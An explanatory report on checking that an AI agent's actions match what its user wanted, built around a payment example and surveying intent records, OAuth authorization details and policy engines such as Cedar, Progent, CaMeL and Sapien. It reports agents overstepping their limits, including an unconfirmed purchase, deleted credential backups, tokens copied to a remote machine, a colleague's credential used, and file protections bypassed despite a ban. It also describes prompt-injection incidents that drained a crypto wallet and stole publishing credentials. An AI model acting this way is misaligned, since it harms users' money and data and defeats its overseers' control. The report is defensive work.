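# Checking that an AI agent's action is what its user wanted

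## Why permission to act does not show that an action was wanted

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for someone, such as answering mail, paying bills, buying supplies, and editing or deleting files. The person or organization it acts for is its principal, or simply the user when that is one individual. To be useful, an agent needs passwords, payment details and access to accounts. But as Wagman writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Banks, shops and company networks have decades of practice in deciding what an account holder may do, but much less in deciding whether that person wants a particular payment. They rarely had to, because when a person clicks "pay", the click is decent evidence that the person wants to pay. When an agent clicks instead, that evidence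 is missing.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe the loop that turns this text into effects. A control program, called the harness, sends the model the user's request and the history of the work so far. The model outputs a tool call, which names a function and gives its input values, such as send_money with a recipient and an amount. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the history and sends the updated history to the model. This repeats until the model outputs that the task is finished. Some tool calls only fetch information. An action is a call that has an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, a message or a deletion.

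The model proposes a call, and ordinary software executes it. Software placed between these two steps can inspect the exact call and stop it before it runs, but it is hard to know what to compare the call with.

### Dana's request

Suppose Dana tells her agent: "Pay this month's Acme invoice and reorder printer toner, no more than $150 for the toner." The invoice is for $1,840. Four separate questions apply to anything the agent then does:

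1. Who is acting? (Is it Dana's agent, or a stranger with her password?)
2. May they act? (Do the bank and Dana's company let this agent pay suppliers, and this much?)
3. Did Dana ask for this?
4. Would Dana want it, if she saw exactly what it does?

Authentication uses passwords and tokens to establish who is making a request, and access control determines whether they have permission. Neither checks whether an action is what the user asked for. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent with permission both to read a company's records and to export them in bulk, because different jobs need different powers. A user asks it to show this period's records and summarize anything odd. If the agent exports all the records, it passes every permission check, even though the user didn't ask for an export. Completing the task doesn't show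 that the user wanted every action the agent took, either. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, point out that users state a goal and let the agent choose how to reach it, and that permission for one method need not cover another.

The gap between what Dana asked for and what she would want is narrower and nastier. Three errors show it.

Dana's company lets her agent buy supplies. She asks it for printer toner at no more than $150, and it orders a $139 cartridge that fits a different printer. The order satisfies every word of her request, but she can't use the cartridge.

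Or the agent pays Acme's invoice to a changed account number. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* explains, citing Australia's national cyber security centre, that criminals often impersonate a supplier to alter banking details. Small businesses are easy targets because they tend to handle account changes by email and on trust. The agent pays the right amount for the right month to the account printed on the invoice. In a sense this payment also fails the third question, because Dana asked to pay Acme, but her sentence contains no account number, so it can't be used to tell the good payment from the bad one. Dana might even have approved the payment herself, as victims of payment scams do. The fourth question therefore has to mean an informed look, where Dana knows whose account it is.

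The agent might also pay the invoice twice. Suppose the bank makes the payment but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent tries again. Zhou and Zhang list retrying an operation whose outcome is unknown as a hazard. Each payment on its own matches what Dana asked for, so software that checks one call at a time will approve both, even though Dana wanted only one.

### What a check can compare an action with

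"What the user wanted" is too loose a phrase to build on. Zhu and Wang split it up:

- Expressed intent is the request as the user stated it, in a channel the system trusts. For Dana, it is her one sentence.
- Inferred intent is the software's interpretation of that request: one payment of $1,840 to Acme for this month, and one order of toner for the office printer at $150 or less.
- Authorized intent is the part of the inferred request that the rules in force also permit. If Dana's company caps agent payments at $1,500, the invoice drops out and only the toner is left.

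The system then stores a bounded version of this on the server and compares each proposed action with it. Its governing rule is $P_{\text{session}}(u) \preceq P_{\text{static}}(a)$, where $u$ is the user's request, $a$ is the application through which the agent works, and $\preceq$ means "no more permissive than". A request can therefore narrow the standing permissions but never widen them.

That rule is useful, but it does not show that the agent did what Dana asked. It holds even when the software has completely misunderstood her, because a badly mistaken record can still fall within the standing permissions. To keep the agent within what Dana asked, the record must also accurately reflect her request, the system must judge the effects of each call correctly, and every call must go through the check. Zhu and Wang rightly state these as conditions.

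Even a faithful record shows only what the user requested, which may differ from what the user wants. Zhu and Wang deliberately base their definition on what the user said and leave aside the user's "unobservable mental state". It is hard to see what else they could do, since no instrument can measure what Dana wants. Tiffany and colleagues accept that this limits their own system, which writes a policy from the user's prompt and enforces it. If a user asks for the wrong file to be deleted, the deletion is within the task, so the system allows it. If the inbox holds mail from two people called Bob and the user writes "reply to Bob", the system permits both replies.

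The want may also not exist yet. Dana probably never thought about cartridge models. She would recognize the wrong one if she saw it, but until then she may have no preference to discover. A check can get closer to her wishes by showing her the action. It can also use other records, such as her last toner order or the account number that Acme has used for years, though it would still be inferring her wishes from records.

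Better requests would solve only part of Dana's problem. If she names the cartridge model, the wrong toner fails the third question, where software has some chance of catching it. Tests of coding agents, which write and change software, show how much a stated limit matters. In one test from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four agents got a casual request to tidy a folder. They should have deleted only two junk files, but three of them also destroyed an old backup of login credentials. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that removing the explicit statement of scope from the prompt raised the rate of such unrequested actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0.0% to 17.1%. According to the survey, this suggests that the agent matches a sentence about limits instead of working the limits out from the task. A more charitable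 reading is that such a sentence is useful information, which helps people behave better too. On either reading, the agent is riskier when users don't state a limit, and most users will leave most limits unstated. Dana, for example, would need more time to spell everything out than to pay the invoice.

### Four causes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a feature that automatically approves or blocks the coding agent's actions, lists four reasons an agent may do something its user didn't want: overeager behavior, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a model with a goal of its own.

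An overeager action is meant to help with the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorized. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services. Operator bought the eggs. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, it spent $31.43 and did not ask for confirmation first, which OpenAI had said it would do before any purchase. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The login was genuine and the account could buy groceries, but Fowler had not asked Operator to buy anything, so this case fails the third question, earlier than Dana's toner does.

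Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, judge whether an agent has gone too far by what a reasonable user would expect. They cite OpenAI's report of a model that copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. In their experiments, they cut real coding sessions off midway and steered the continuation toward a situation that might tempt the model to overstep. In one setup, the agent's credential fails while a colleague's valid one sits in a nearby file. The three models they tested used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. Across all the setups, the rates of overstepping ranged from 1% to 94% and depended more on the situation than on the model. Clear instructions may not be enough to prevent this. When the researchers added an explicit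 written ban on getting around file protections, two of the models stopped doing so, but the third, Kimi K3, continued.

In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. In a case Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic doesn't assign the case to a cause. One could also fairly call it overeager, since the agent guessed when it could have asked, so the two causes overlap.

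Prompt injection is text planted in something an agent reads to redirect it from the user's task. In May 2026 someone posted a message in Morse code on the social network X, aimed at the chatbot Grok and at Bankrbot, an automated trading bot linked to it. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), the message tricked the bots into transferring 3 billion DRB tokens, a cryptocurrency, out of a verified wallet. The tokens were worth between $150,000 and $200,000, the two figures given in press reports collected by the AI Incident Database. The wallet was genuine, and the bots had the power to use it.

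An injection can also do damage indirectly. In February 2026 an attacker reportedly used one against an agent that sorted incoming bug reports for Cline, a maker of coding tools, and obtained credentials for publishing Cline's software. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that a still-valid token was then used to publish an unauthorized version, which installed an extra program on users' machines. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attacker used that token to authenticate with the public registry. A registry that checks only whether a token is valid cannot distinguish an attacker from the token's rightful holder.

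The last cause is a model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it tests for this in every model it releases. Lim and Neo distinguish this from overeagerness because an overeager agent is still trying to achieve what the user wants.

The same error in Dana's example can have different causes. If the false account number is on a convincing forged invoice, the agent has made an honest mistake that a clerk might also make. If the email contains a hidden instruction to use a different account, the cause is prompt injection, though the money goes to the same place. Anthropic's response to all four causes is to block the action, which a check on actions can do without knowing the cause. The cause does affect which evidence to trust, since a hijacked agent's explanations are worthless as evidence.

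### Terms from security and testing

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Zhu and Wang use hashes to detect whether a call has changed between review and execution. The system computes a hash of the reviewed call, "delete rec-123", and if the target has become rec-124 by the time the call runs, the hashes won't match.

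A digital signature carries information about who made it, unlike a hash, which anyone can compute. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the document to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the document since. If Dana signs "pay $1,840 to this account", the bank can later show that her key was used to sign those exact details, but not that she read them or that the account is Acme's.

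A reference monitor is a component that every action must pass through and that the agent cannot bypass. Software that inspects each send_money call is not a reference monitor if the agent can bypass it by sending money through a browser window open on Dana's bank.

Two numbers describe how well a check performs. The miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of unwanted actions that it lets through, and the false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of wanted actions that it stops. Neither is enough alone, because a check that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Both rates also depend on who sorted the actions into wanted and unwanted beforehand, and how. Anthropic measures its misses over "dangerous" actions, but an action can be unwanted without being dangerous, such as ordering toner for the wrong printer.

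Error rates can also make a check look better than it is when unwanted actions are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a month, of which 10 are unwanted, and a check has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The check stops 8 of the unwanted payments and lets 2 through. It also stops about 20 of the 990 wanted ones, so most of the stopped payments that someone has to review are fine.

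## Writing down what the user wants in a form that can be checked

Before software can check a bank transfer against Dana's request to "pay this month's Acme invoice", the request has to become an intent specification, a structured record of what she wants that is precise enough to compare with an action. Software can then compare the transfer's amount with $1,840 and its account number with the one in the record.

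### The fields

An instruction must settle at least three things before an agent can act safely, according to Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*: the action, the exact object, and the environment, such as a test system or a live one. They take these from an access-control model by NIST, the US standards institute. An agent that spends money needs a longer list:

- Action: what the agent may do, such as pay, buy, send or delete.
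- Object: the particular invoice, product, message or file.
- Counterparty: who receives the money, order or data, with an exact identifier such as an account number.
- Amount: an exact figure or a ceiling.
- Number of times: without this, a record that permits one payment permits ten.
- Time window: when the action should take effect.
- Expiry: when the record stops permitting anything, even if the agent has not acted yet.
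- Forbidden effects: things the agent might otherwise do along the way, such as saving new bank details.
- Points for asking: conditions under which the agent must stop and come back to the user.

A record of the user's request doesn't need a field for every input to a call. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) calls an input "authority-bearing" if changing it can change whom or what the call reaches. An email's recipient is authority-bearing, but its subject line is not. The paper's system, IntentFlow, checks authority-bearing inputs against the record but lets the agent draw content from documents. Given correct records, it stopped all 134 attacks on authority-bearing inputs, but 24 of 32 attacks on content got through.

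### Dana's specification

Dana asked for two actions, so she needs two records. A single record holding both actions and both amounts might let the agent spend $1,840 on toner.

| Field | Invoice | Toner |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay (stated) | Buy (stated) |
| Object | This month's invoice (stated) | Printer toner (stated), same model as the last order (inferred) |
| Counterparty | Acme (stated), at the account number in the company's supplier records (inferred) | The shop used last time (inferred) |
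| Amount | Exactly $1,840 (inferred from the invoice) | At most $150 (stated), including delivery (inferred) |
| Number of times | Once (inferred) | One order (inferred) |
| Time window | By the due date (inferred) | This week (inferred) |
| Expiry | On payment, or after seven days (inferred) | On purchase, or after seven days (inferred) |
| Forbidden effects | Changing Acme's stored bank details (inferred) | Starting a subscription (inferred) |
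| Ask Dana if | The invoice shows a different account, or an earlier attempt has an unknown outcome (inferred) | That model is unavailable or costs too much (inferred) |

Most of the table is inferred, including the $1,840, which Dana never mentioned. A check that used this table would catch the changed account, because the account number comes from the supplier records, not the invoice. It would catch the second payment if the software keeps track of the first. It would catch the wrong cartridge only because Dana wrote "reorder", which points to an earlier purchase. If she had written "buy toner", the model field might have stayed blank. If she has replaced the printer since that purchase, the check would block an order for the right cartridge.

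### Who writes the specification

The most exact method is a form that Dana fills in herself. A form can also prompt her for things she hasn't thought about, such as the cartridge model. But filling it in takes time, so it suits recurring jobs, where she only has to fill it in once.

Alternatively, the agent can draw up a plan that lists every operation, and Dana approves the whole list before anything runs. She then sees combinations of steps that might look harmless one at a time. The weakness is that the agent writes the plan, possibly after reading a malicious email. (How often users reject plans is a matter for the section on confirmation.)

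A shorter option is a read-back, in which the agent restates the request for the user to confirm. *OverAct* (2026), which measures how far agents exceed their requests, includes a prompt that tells the agent to "state in one sentence what the user is explicitly asking for" and then do only that. Nobody confirms the sentence in that version, so it is just a reminder to the model. Dana would learn nothing new from "You want to pay Acme and buy toner." For her confirmation to be useful, the read-back should include the agent's guesses, such as "$1,840 to the account ending 6789, once," so that she can correct them.

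The fourth method has a language model draft the specification from the user's words and the tool descriptions alone. In the *ToolFence* system (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a separate model call turns the request into a list of permitted tools, effects, sources for each input, and budgets. That call receives no emails, web pages or tool results. *CapLite* (2026) describes a similar planner that either copies each input from the request or leaves a placeholder for it.

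This isolation keeps an attacker from writing the specification. If the agent read Acme's email before drafting the specification, a hidden instruction in the email could put the attacker's account number there, and every later check would approve the payment. Zhu and Wang therefore derive their record only from the user's authenticated message. If the user asks for a summary of an attachment that contains an instruction to export all records, their record still permits only reading and summarizing.

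An isolated model can't see the invoice, though, so it can't fill in $1,840 and can only record where the amount must come from. It also relies on tool descriptions, which outsiders sometimes write. ToolFence limits this risk by using only descriptions that its own controller holds. An isolated model can also misinterpret Dana's request as easily as any other model.

### OAuth scopes and Rich Authorization Requests

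Many online services already have a format for granting limited permission. OAuth is a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without their password. The service gives the program a token with scopes, which are short labels for what the program may do, such as "read contacts" or "make payments".

Scopes are adequate for permission to read a profile, as Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell explain in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, but not for permission to transfer 45 euros to one particular merchant. A "make payments" scope would cover Dana's correct payment, the payment to the changed account and the duplicate. Their standard, RFC 9396, adds a field called authorization_details, which holds structured objects. Dana's invoice might look like this:

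```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "1840.00"},
  "creditorName": "Acme",
  "creditorAccount": {"accountNumber": "000123456789"},
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Acme invoice, this month"
}
```

The server that issues tokens uses this object to ask Dana for consent, then works with the payment service to enforce what she approved. The server must reject an object with unknown fields, so that a misspelled limit causes an error rather than being ignored. Combining permissions in one object can grant more than intended, because the object allows every combination of its values. An object that lists "read" and "write" along with "contacts" and "photos" grants all four combinations. To allow only reading contacts and writing photos, the program has to send two objects.

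The sample still has no field for "once" or for an expiry date. *Policy, Lifecycle, and Intent Extensions for OAuth Rich Authorization Requests*, a draft proposal (Chen and Su, 2026), points out that the standard has no common way to express the user's intent or how long the permission lasts. The standard also has no general method for comparing two objects, since each service defines its own fields. For example, "write" may include "read" in one service but not in another. A developer checking that an action stays within the permission must therefore write the comparison separately for each service.

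In a newer draft, *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), the bank writes the object instead. It describes the payment it is about to make, adds a transaction number and an expiry time, and signs the result. The agent must pass this on unchanged, and any description the agent writes itself is only advisory. Dana then learns what the bank will do, which helps if the agent is confused or hijacked, but the bank doesn't learn what she wanted.

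### Testing a stored record of intent

Zhu and Wang added their record, which they call an intent certificate, to a gateway that already held risky changes for review. A model reads the request and drafts the certificate. The server stores it with a hash of the request, the identities of the user and session, the kinds of action allowed and denied, limits on resources and effects, a confidence score and an expiry time. The server then hides the tools that the request doesn't justify and compares each proposed call with the limits. If the user asks for an entry of 23.50, a call with 2350 fails this check. If the confidence score is low, the user is asked a question, and a high-risk action needs confirmation whatever the score.

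Drafting the certificates was the weak part. Three language models each drafted certificates for 55 invented requests. They identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases, but the right limits on resources in only 18% to 58%. For example, they usually identified a request to delete something as a deletion, but often got wrong which records the user meant.

In the full test, the same models each attempted 34 tasks three times. In 198 of these trials, the request was ambiguous or something pushed the agent to go beyond it. The system executed no unsafe actions in these trials, but it accepted 40 unsafe drafts, which are proposed changes that wait for a person's review. In 24 of these drafts, the agent inflated an amount, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to expose it. The other 108 trials were harmless, and the system completed none of them without review. It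 produced a usable draft in 36, and most of the others failed because the agent produced a malformed call. When Zhu and Wang rescored the trials with a stricter reading of the limits, the number of unsafe drafts fell to 0, but the number of usable drafts also fell, from 36 to 15.

The result of zero unsafe actions is weak evidence for the certificates, because the gateway also executed none without them in a scripted test of 176 tasks, and the researchers didn't test real models without certificates. The weak limits are a more useful finding, because a record that permits "a payment" without specifying the account, amount or number of payments would allow both of Dana's payment errors. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

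The prototype's certificates expire only after a set time. Zhu and Wang say a production system would also need them to expire once the action is completed. Without this, a certificate that is still valid after the first payment to Acme would permit a second one, unless the gateway detects the repeat in some other way.

### Two suppliers called Acme

Suppose Dana's company has two suppliers called Acme. Her request then doesn't specify which one is the target, and agents handle this kind of gap worst. Ji and colleagues took 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code, and varied only the wording. When the instruction named a unique target, the agents did exactly the right thing in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%, and they acted on a wrong target in 75.1%. Vague wording about the action did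 less harm, with the rate falling from 50.9% to 29.4%.

Looking up the name in a trusted directory isn't enough, because both Acmes are in it. Ameur and colleagues tested 50 cases like this, including one where the user wrote "my manager" and the agent picked the legal team's address from the company directory. A check that only verified that the value came from a trusted source approved all 50. IntentFlow, which uses a hand-written list that links each phrase to one address, stopped all 50. If a phrase isn't on the list, the system can block the action or ask the user. In a separate test with 30 legitimate requests to reach online services, the system let 14 through when it was set to block and 28 when it was set to ask, assuming that the user always answers correctly.

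Whether to ask also depends on the stakes. If one Acme sent 19 of the last 20 invoices, an agent that always guessed that one would be wrong about 5% of the time. On a payment of $1,840, that is an average loss of $92 if the money can't be recovered, so it is worth asking Dana a question that takes her ten seconds. On a $5 payment, it probably isn't. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes that an agent ask only when the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the goal and improve its use of tools. For payments, the agent should also consider how much money a wrong guess could lose. Agents don't seem to weigh the stakes unprompted. In tests by Ji and colleagues, they acted in 64.0% of runs when a mistake would affect a shared live system and in 65.5% when it would stay contained.

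### What agents fail to ask

Agents are even less likely to ask about a limit that nobody has mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. With full instructions, 77.0% of runs finished the task and 98.7% obeyed its restrictions. When the instructions left out the restrictions, 77.5% still finished, but only 4.7% obeyed them. This drop is partly by design, since the tasks offered tempting tools that were off limits, and no agent can reliably follow a rule it hasn't seen. But a user who checked only whether the task was finished would have missed the violations. *AM-Bench* estimates that answering the agents' questions would have raised success by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 when the restrictions were missing. It recommends that users first state what the agent may do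 and access.

The timing of a question also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents missing information at fixed points during a task. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded at least once in three tries 40% of the time without the information, 78% when they got it a tenth of the way through, and 44% when they got it halfway through. Supplying a missing input, such as which file to use, still helped until about the midpoint. When left to decide for themselves, the models asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. For a payment, a question is of almost no use once the money has been sent.

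Telling a model to ask for clarification does not work reliably. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing, so they use separate rewards to train when to ask and how to ask. How often a model asks also depends on the surrounding software. Ji and colleagues report that one model asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own harness and in 10.5% in another, and they suspect that the first offers a more obvious way to ask. These results are a good reason to write into the specification when the agent should ask, so that ordinary software can trigger the question regardless of what the model would do.

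A request like "handle my inbox" has no definite goal, target or limit, and a single question won't supply them. The worst response would be a broad permission to read, send and delete. Zhu and Wang's rule for compound requests suggests a better one. The first record permits only reading and summarizing, so the agent can show Dana, for example, three messages that need replies and forty that look like junk. Dana chooses which to answer or delete, and the system issues a new record for each reply or deletion. This is slower than what she asked for, but she sees and chooses each action before the agent is permitted to take it.

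### When the request points to a document

Dana's request relies on a document for part of its specification, since the amount is on the invoice. In a similar case, one of those that motivated ToolFence, a user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, and a message from elsewhere gives a different account. Li and colleagues tie the recipient to the bill the user pointed to, so the account from the message fails the check. *ROPE* (2026) likewise has a model decide which sources are permitted, using only trusted input, before the agent starts work.

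If the invoice is forged, the rule "Pay whoever the invoice names" would approve the error that Dana most needs to avoid. Her specification therefore takes the amount from the invoice and the account from the supplier records. Zhou and Zhang's general distinction applies here: a document can supply facts for a decision without having the authority to permit anything.

That distinction is harder to apply to a to-do list, because its lines are instructions. If Dana writes "do everything on my to-do list", anyone who can edit the list can give her agent orders. Ignoring all instructions in documents would be safe but not very useful, since even logging in to a website can mean following its directions to fetch a code from an email. A reasonable compromise is to treat the list as a set of draft requests. The software copies the list, so that later edits have no effect, and turns each line into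 its own specification. It then reads back to Dana every line that would make the agent spend money or send or delete something, and she should notice any that she didn't write.

### Whether a specification can be complete

No specification will contain everything Dana cares about. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that users can't list every permission in advance, because new sub-goals appear and circumstances change while the agent works. Zhou and Zhang add that people may find it hard to say what they want before the work begins, as with Dana and the cartridge model.

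The best reply is that a specification only needs to rule out the serious errors. Software can rule out many of these by default if it refuses whatever the record doesn't permit, so Dana never has to think of "don't delete my files". If she forgets a permission, she has to answer a question or wait, and in ToolFence a separate model can review the gap and add the missing permission. She can concentrate on the few fields where a mistake is expensive. A payment to a criminal's account may lose her $1,840 for good, while the wrong toner costs $139 and she might have to make a trip to return it.

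This is convincing for payments, where the costly errors are few and familiar. It is less convincing where the harm lies outside the fields. On tasks involving live infrastructure, such as traffic routing and alerts, Ji and colleagues found that agents exceeded the intended scope in 59.8% to 77.2% of runs, compared with at most 37.6% on other tasks, because a change to one named item changed how a shared system behaved. Messages are also difficult, because an email can go to the right client, once, on the right day, and still cause harm through what it says.

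## Enforcing the specification with a policy engine

Once Dana's request is stored as a record, a policy engine can compare every call with it. A policy engine is ordinary software that allows or denies each action by fixed rules, without using a language model. Its effectiveness depends on whether every call goes through it and on what its rules can refer to. For example, a rule that can't refer to earlier calls can't stop a second payment.

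### The hook before each call

When the model outputs a tool call, the harness normally runs it at once. A hook is code that the harness runs first, and the call goes ahead only if the hook allows it. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes such a hook. The agent has a "passport", a signed record of what it may do and within what limits, such as $5,000 per payment. The policy engine checks that the passport is active, that it covers this kind of action, that a policy exists for the action, and that the call breaks none of the policy's rules. If any check fails or the engine is unreachable, the harness doesn't run the call. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, not counting network time.

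Because the harness runs the hook, a malicious email can change what the model proposes but not whether the check happens. A check on the wording of the request is easier to get around. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026) demonstrate a system with both checks in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*. The wording check blocked a request to delete every contact in a customer database. They then simulated a paraphrase that got past it, and the agent wrote code to drop a database. The tool check, which looks at the tools the agent is about to use, paused the run until a person approved.

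Uchibeke tested the hook in a public game with a $5,000 prize, in which players tried to talk a banking agent into making transfers. On the easiest level, where the policy allowed nearly everything, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). On the hardest level, none of 879 did. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the policy on that level had "zero capabilities, $0 limit" and would have refused an honest payment too. Dana could get the same result by not connecting her agent to the bank. The more useful finding is that players often convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, and the engine still refused it because the amount or the recipient was outside the limits. (Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software.)

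All of this assumes that the agent has no other way to act. Zhou and Zhang describe how a correct policy's limits can fail to reach the service that performs the action. In their example, the policy permits sending one summary to Alice, but the credential issued for the job permits sending any mail, so the mail service would accept a message to anyone. Dana's agent might likewise hold a bank token valid for any payment. Only the hook would then enforce the rule about Acme's account, and a script that the agent starts with that token would bypass the hook.

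### From a list of tools to rules for one task

The simplest policy is a list of permitted tools. For Dana's invoice, the list would be `read_invoice, read_supplier, send_money`. This stops the agent from deleting her files, but lets it send any amount to any account, any number of times.

The next step is to put conditions on the inputs of a call. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is made for such rules. A standing rule for Dana's company might be:

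```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"dana-agent",
  action == Action::"send_money",
  resource in AccountGroup::"approved-suppliers"
)
when { context.amount_usd <= 5000 };
```

This catches the changed account number, provided the agent can't edit the list of approved suppliers. It doesn't catch the second payment, and it would let the agent pay Acme $4,900. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that applies Cedar rules to agents. A gateway intercepts each request to a tool and evaluates it before granting access. Staff can write the rules in plain English, and the service converts them to Cedar. According to AWS, it also checks the result against the tools' definitions and flags rules that are too loose or too strict. Open Policy Agent, another open-source engine, can do the same job with rules in its own language, Rego.

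The main weakness of a standing rule is that it has to suit every task. An agent should send money when Dana asks it to pay Acme, but not when she asks for a summary of her inbox. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, therefore propose Conseca, a system in which a language model writes new rules for each request. Conseca gives the model the request, the tool descriptions and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as the user's address book. The model returns conditions for using each tool, with a human-readable reason for each, and ordinary code enforces those conditions. If the supplier records are trusted, the rule for Dana's payment could be "`send_money` only to account 000123456789". A rule limiting the amount is harder to write, because the amount is on the invoice, which the model mustn't be given.

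In a small test of 20 office tasks, an agent completed an average of 12.0 with Conseca and 14.0 without any policy. The researchers also planted an email containing a request to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails. But generated rules can contain ordinary programming mistakes. One of the paper's sample rules is meant to restrict replies to addresses at work.com. As printed, it only checks that the address contains "@work.com", so it would also accept bob@work.com.example.net.

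*Progent*, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), can fill in a missing amount later. It blocks any call that no rule allows, and a model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. After the agent reads the invoice, the model might tighten Dana's rule from "any amount" to "$1,840". Each proposal goes to a solver, a program that can prove statements about logical formulas. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, the solver checks whether

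$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

holds for the new policy $P'$. If it does, the new policy permits nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise someone has to approve the change, or a setting does so for them. In the researchers' tests only 6% of updates needed approval.

Progent's evaluation used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted prompt injections. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test setup automatically approved every expansion of the rules. The initial rules, written from the user's request before the agent had read anything, cut the rate to 2.5% on their own, so they provided most of the protection.

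The solver can guarantee that a change to the rules adds no permissions, but not that the remaining permissions are the ones the user wanted. Suppose Dana's first rule permits a payment to any account, and the agent then reads an invoice with a false account number. Restricting the rule to that account removes permissions, so Progent applies the change without asking anyone, and the agent can then pay only the criminal's account. To prevent this, the first rule has to specify where the account number must come from.

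In both systems, a rule that checks a single call would not stop the second payment, because the first payment doesn't change whether the rule matches. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this gap with the example of an agent that floods inboxes with individually harmless emails. Uchibeke's hook has the same gap, since each transfer in a series of small ones can stay under the limit.

### CaMeL and information-flow control

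Other systems track where data came from. In CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and returns values to that program. An instruction hidden in an invoice therefore can't add a step, though it can still change a value such as the account number. To catch that, CaMeL records the origin of each value and checks it against a policy when the program calls a tool. Information-flow systems, such as the one in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), label data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. A rule can then refuse any payment whose account number is labeled untrusted, which would catch Dana's changed account.

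These methods do little to prevent an agent's own mistakes. Tiffany and colleagues point out that information-flow systems automatically approve an action if no untrusted data influenced it. Such a system would therefore let an agent buy the wrong cartridge from a trusted catalog or pay twice by mistake. Someone also has to assign the labels. CaMeL's program is fixed before the work starts, which suits a task like Dana's better than one where each step depends on what the agent finds. Its protection also covers only a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when one agent passes untrusted text to another as an instruction.

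### How Sapien uses what has already happened

Sapien, the policy engine that Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, has rules for whole sequences of calls. Its notation comes from regular expressions, which programmers use to describe patterns in text. A dot means "then", a plus sign means "or", an asterisk means "any number of times", and two vertical bars mean that two jobs may run side by side with their steps mixed. A policy for Dana's invoice could look like this:

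```
read_invoice(supplier="Acme")@inv
  . read_supplier(name="Acme")@sup
  . send_money(account=PREDICATE(on_file),
               amount=PREDICATE(as_billed))

def on_file(value):
    return value == sup.result["account"]

def as_billed(value):
    return value == inv.result["amount"]
```

The marks `@inv` and `@sup` store the results of the first two calls in variables. The third line allows a payment only if its account number matches the supplier record and its amount matches the invoice. A model writes all of this, including the two short Python functions, without seeing the invoice, so it has to choose a source for each value.

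The policy's protection depends on which source the model chooses. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", Tiffany and colleagues list three failures that their policy stops: paying before reading the list of invoices, paying a different supplier, and paying a made-up amount. They don't list a changed account number. If the model had written `inv.result` instead of `sup.result` in the first function, as it easily could have, Sapien would enforce payment to whatever account the invoice shows.

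To apply the policy, Sapien turns it into an automaton, a map of states and the steps allowed between them. Dana's automaton has four states: nothing done, invoice read, supplier looked up, and paid. Sapien allows a call only if the current state has a step for that call and the step's conditions hold. No step leads out of "paid", so Sapien blocks a second payment.

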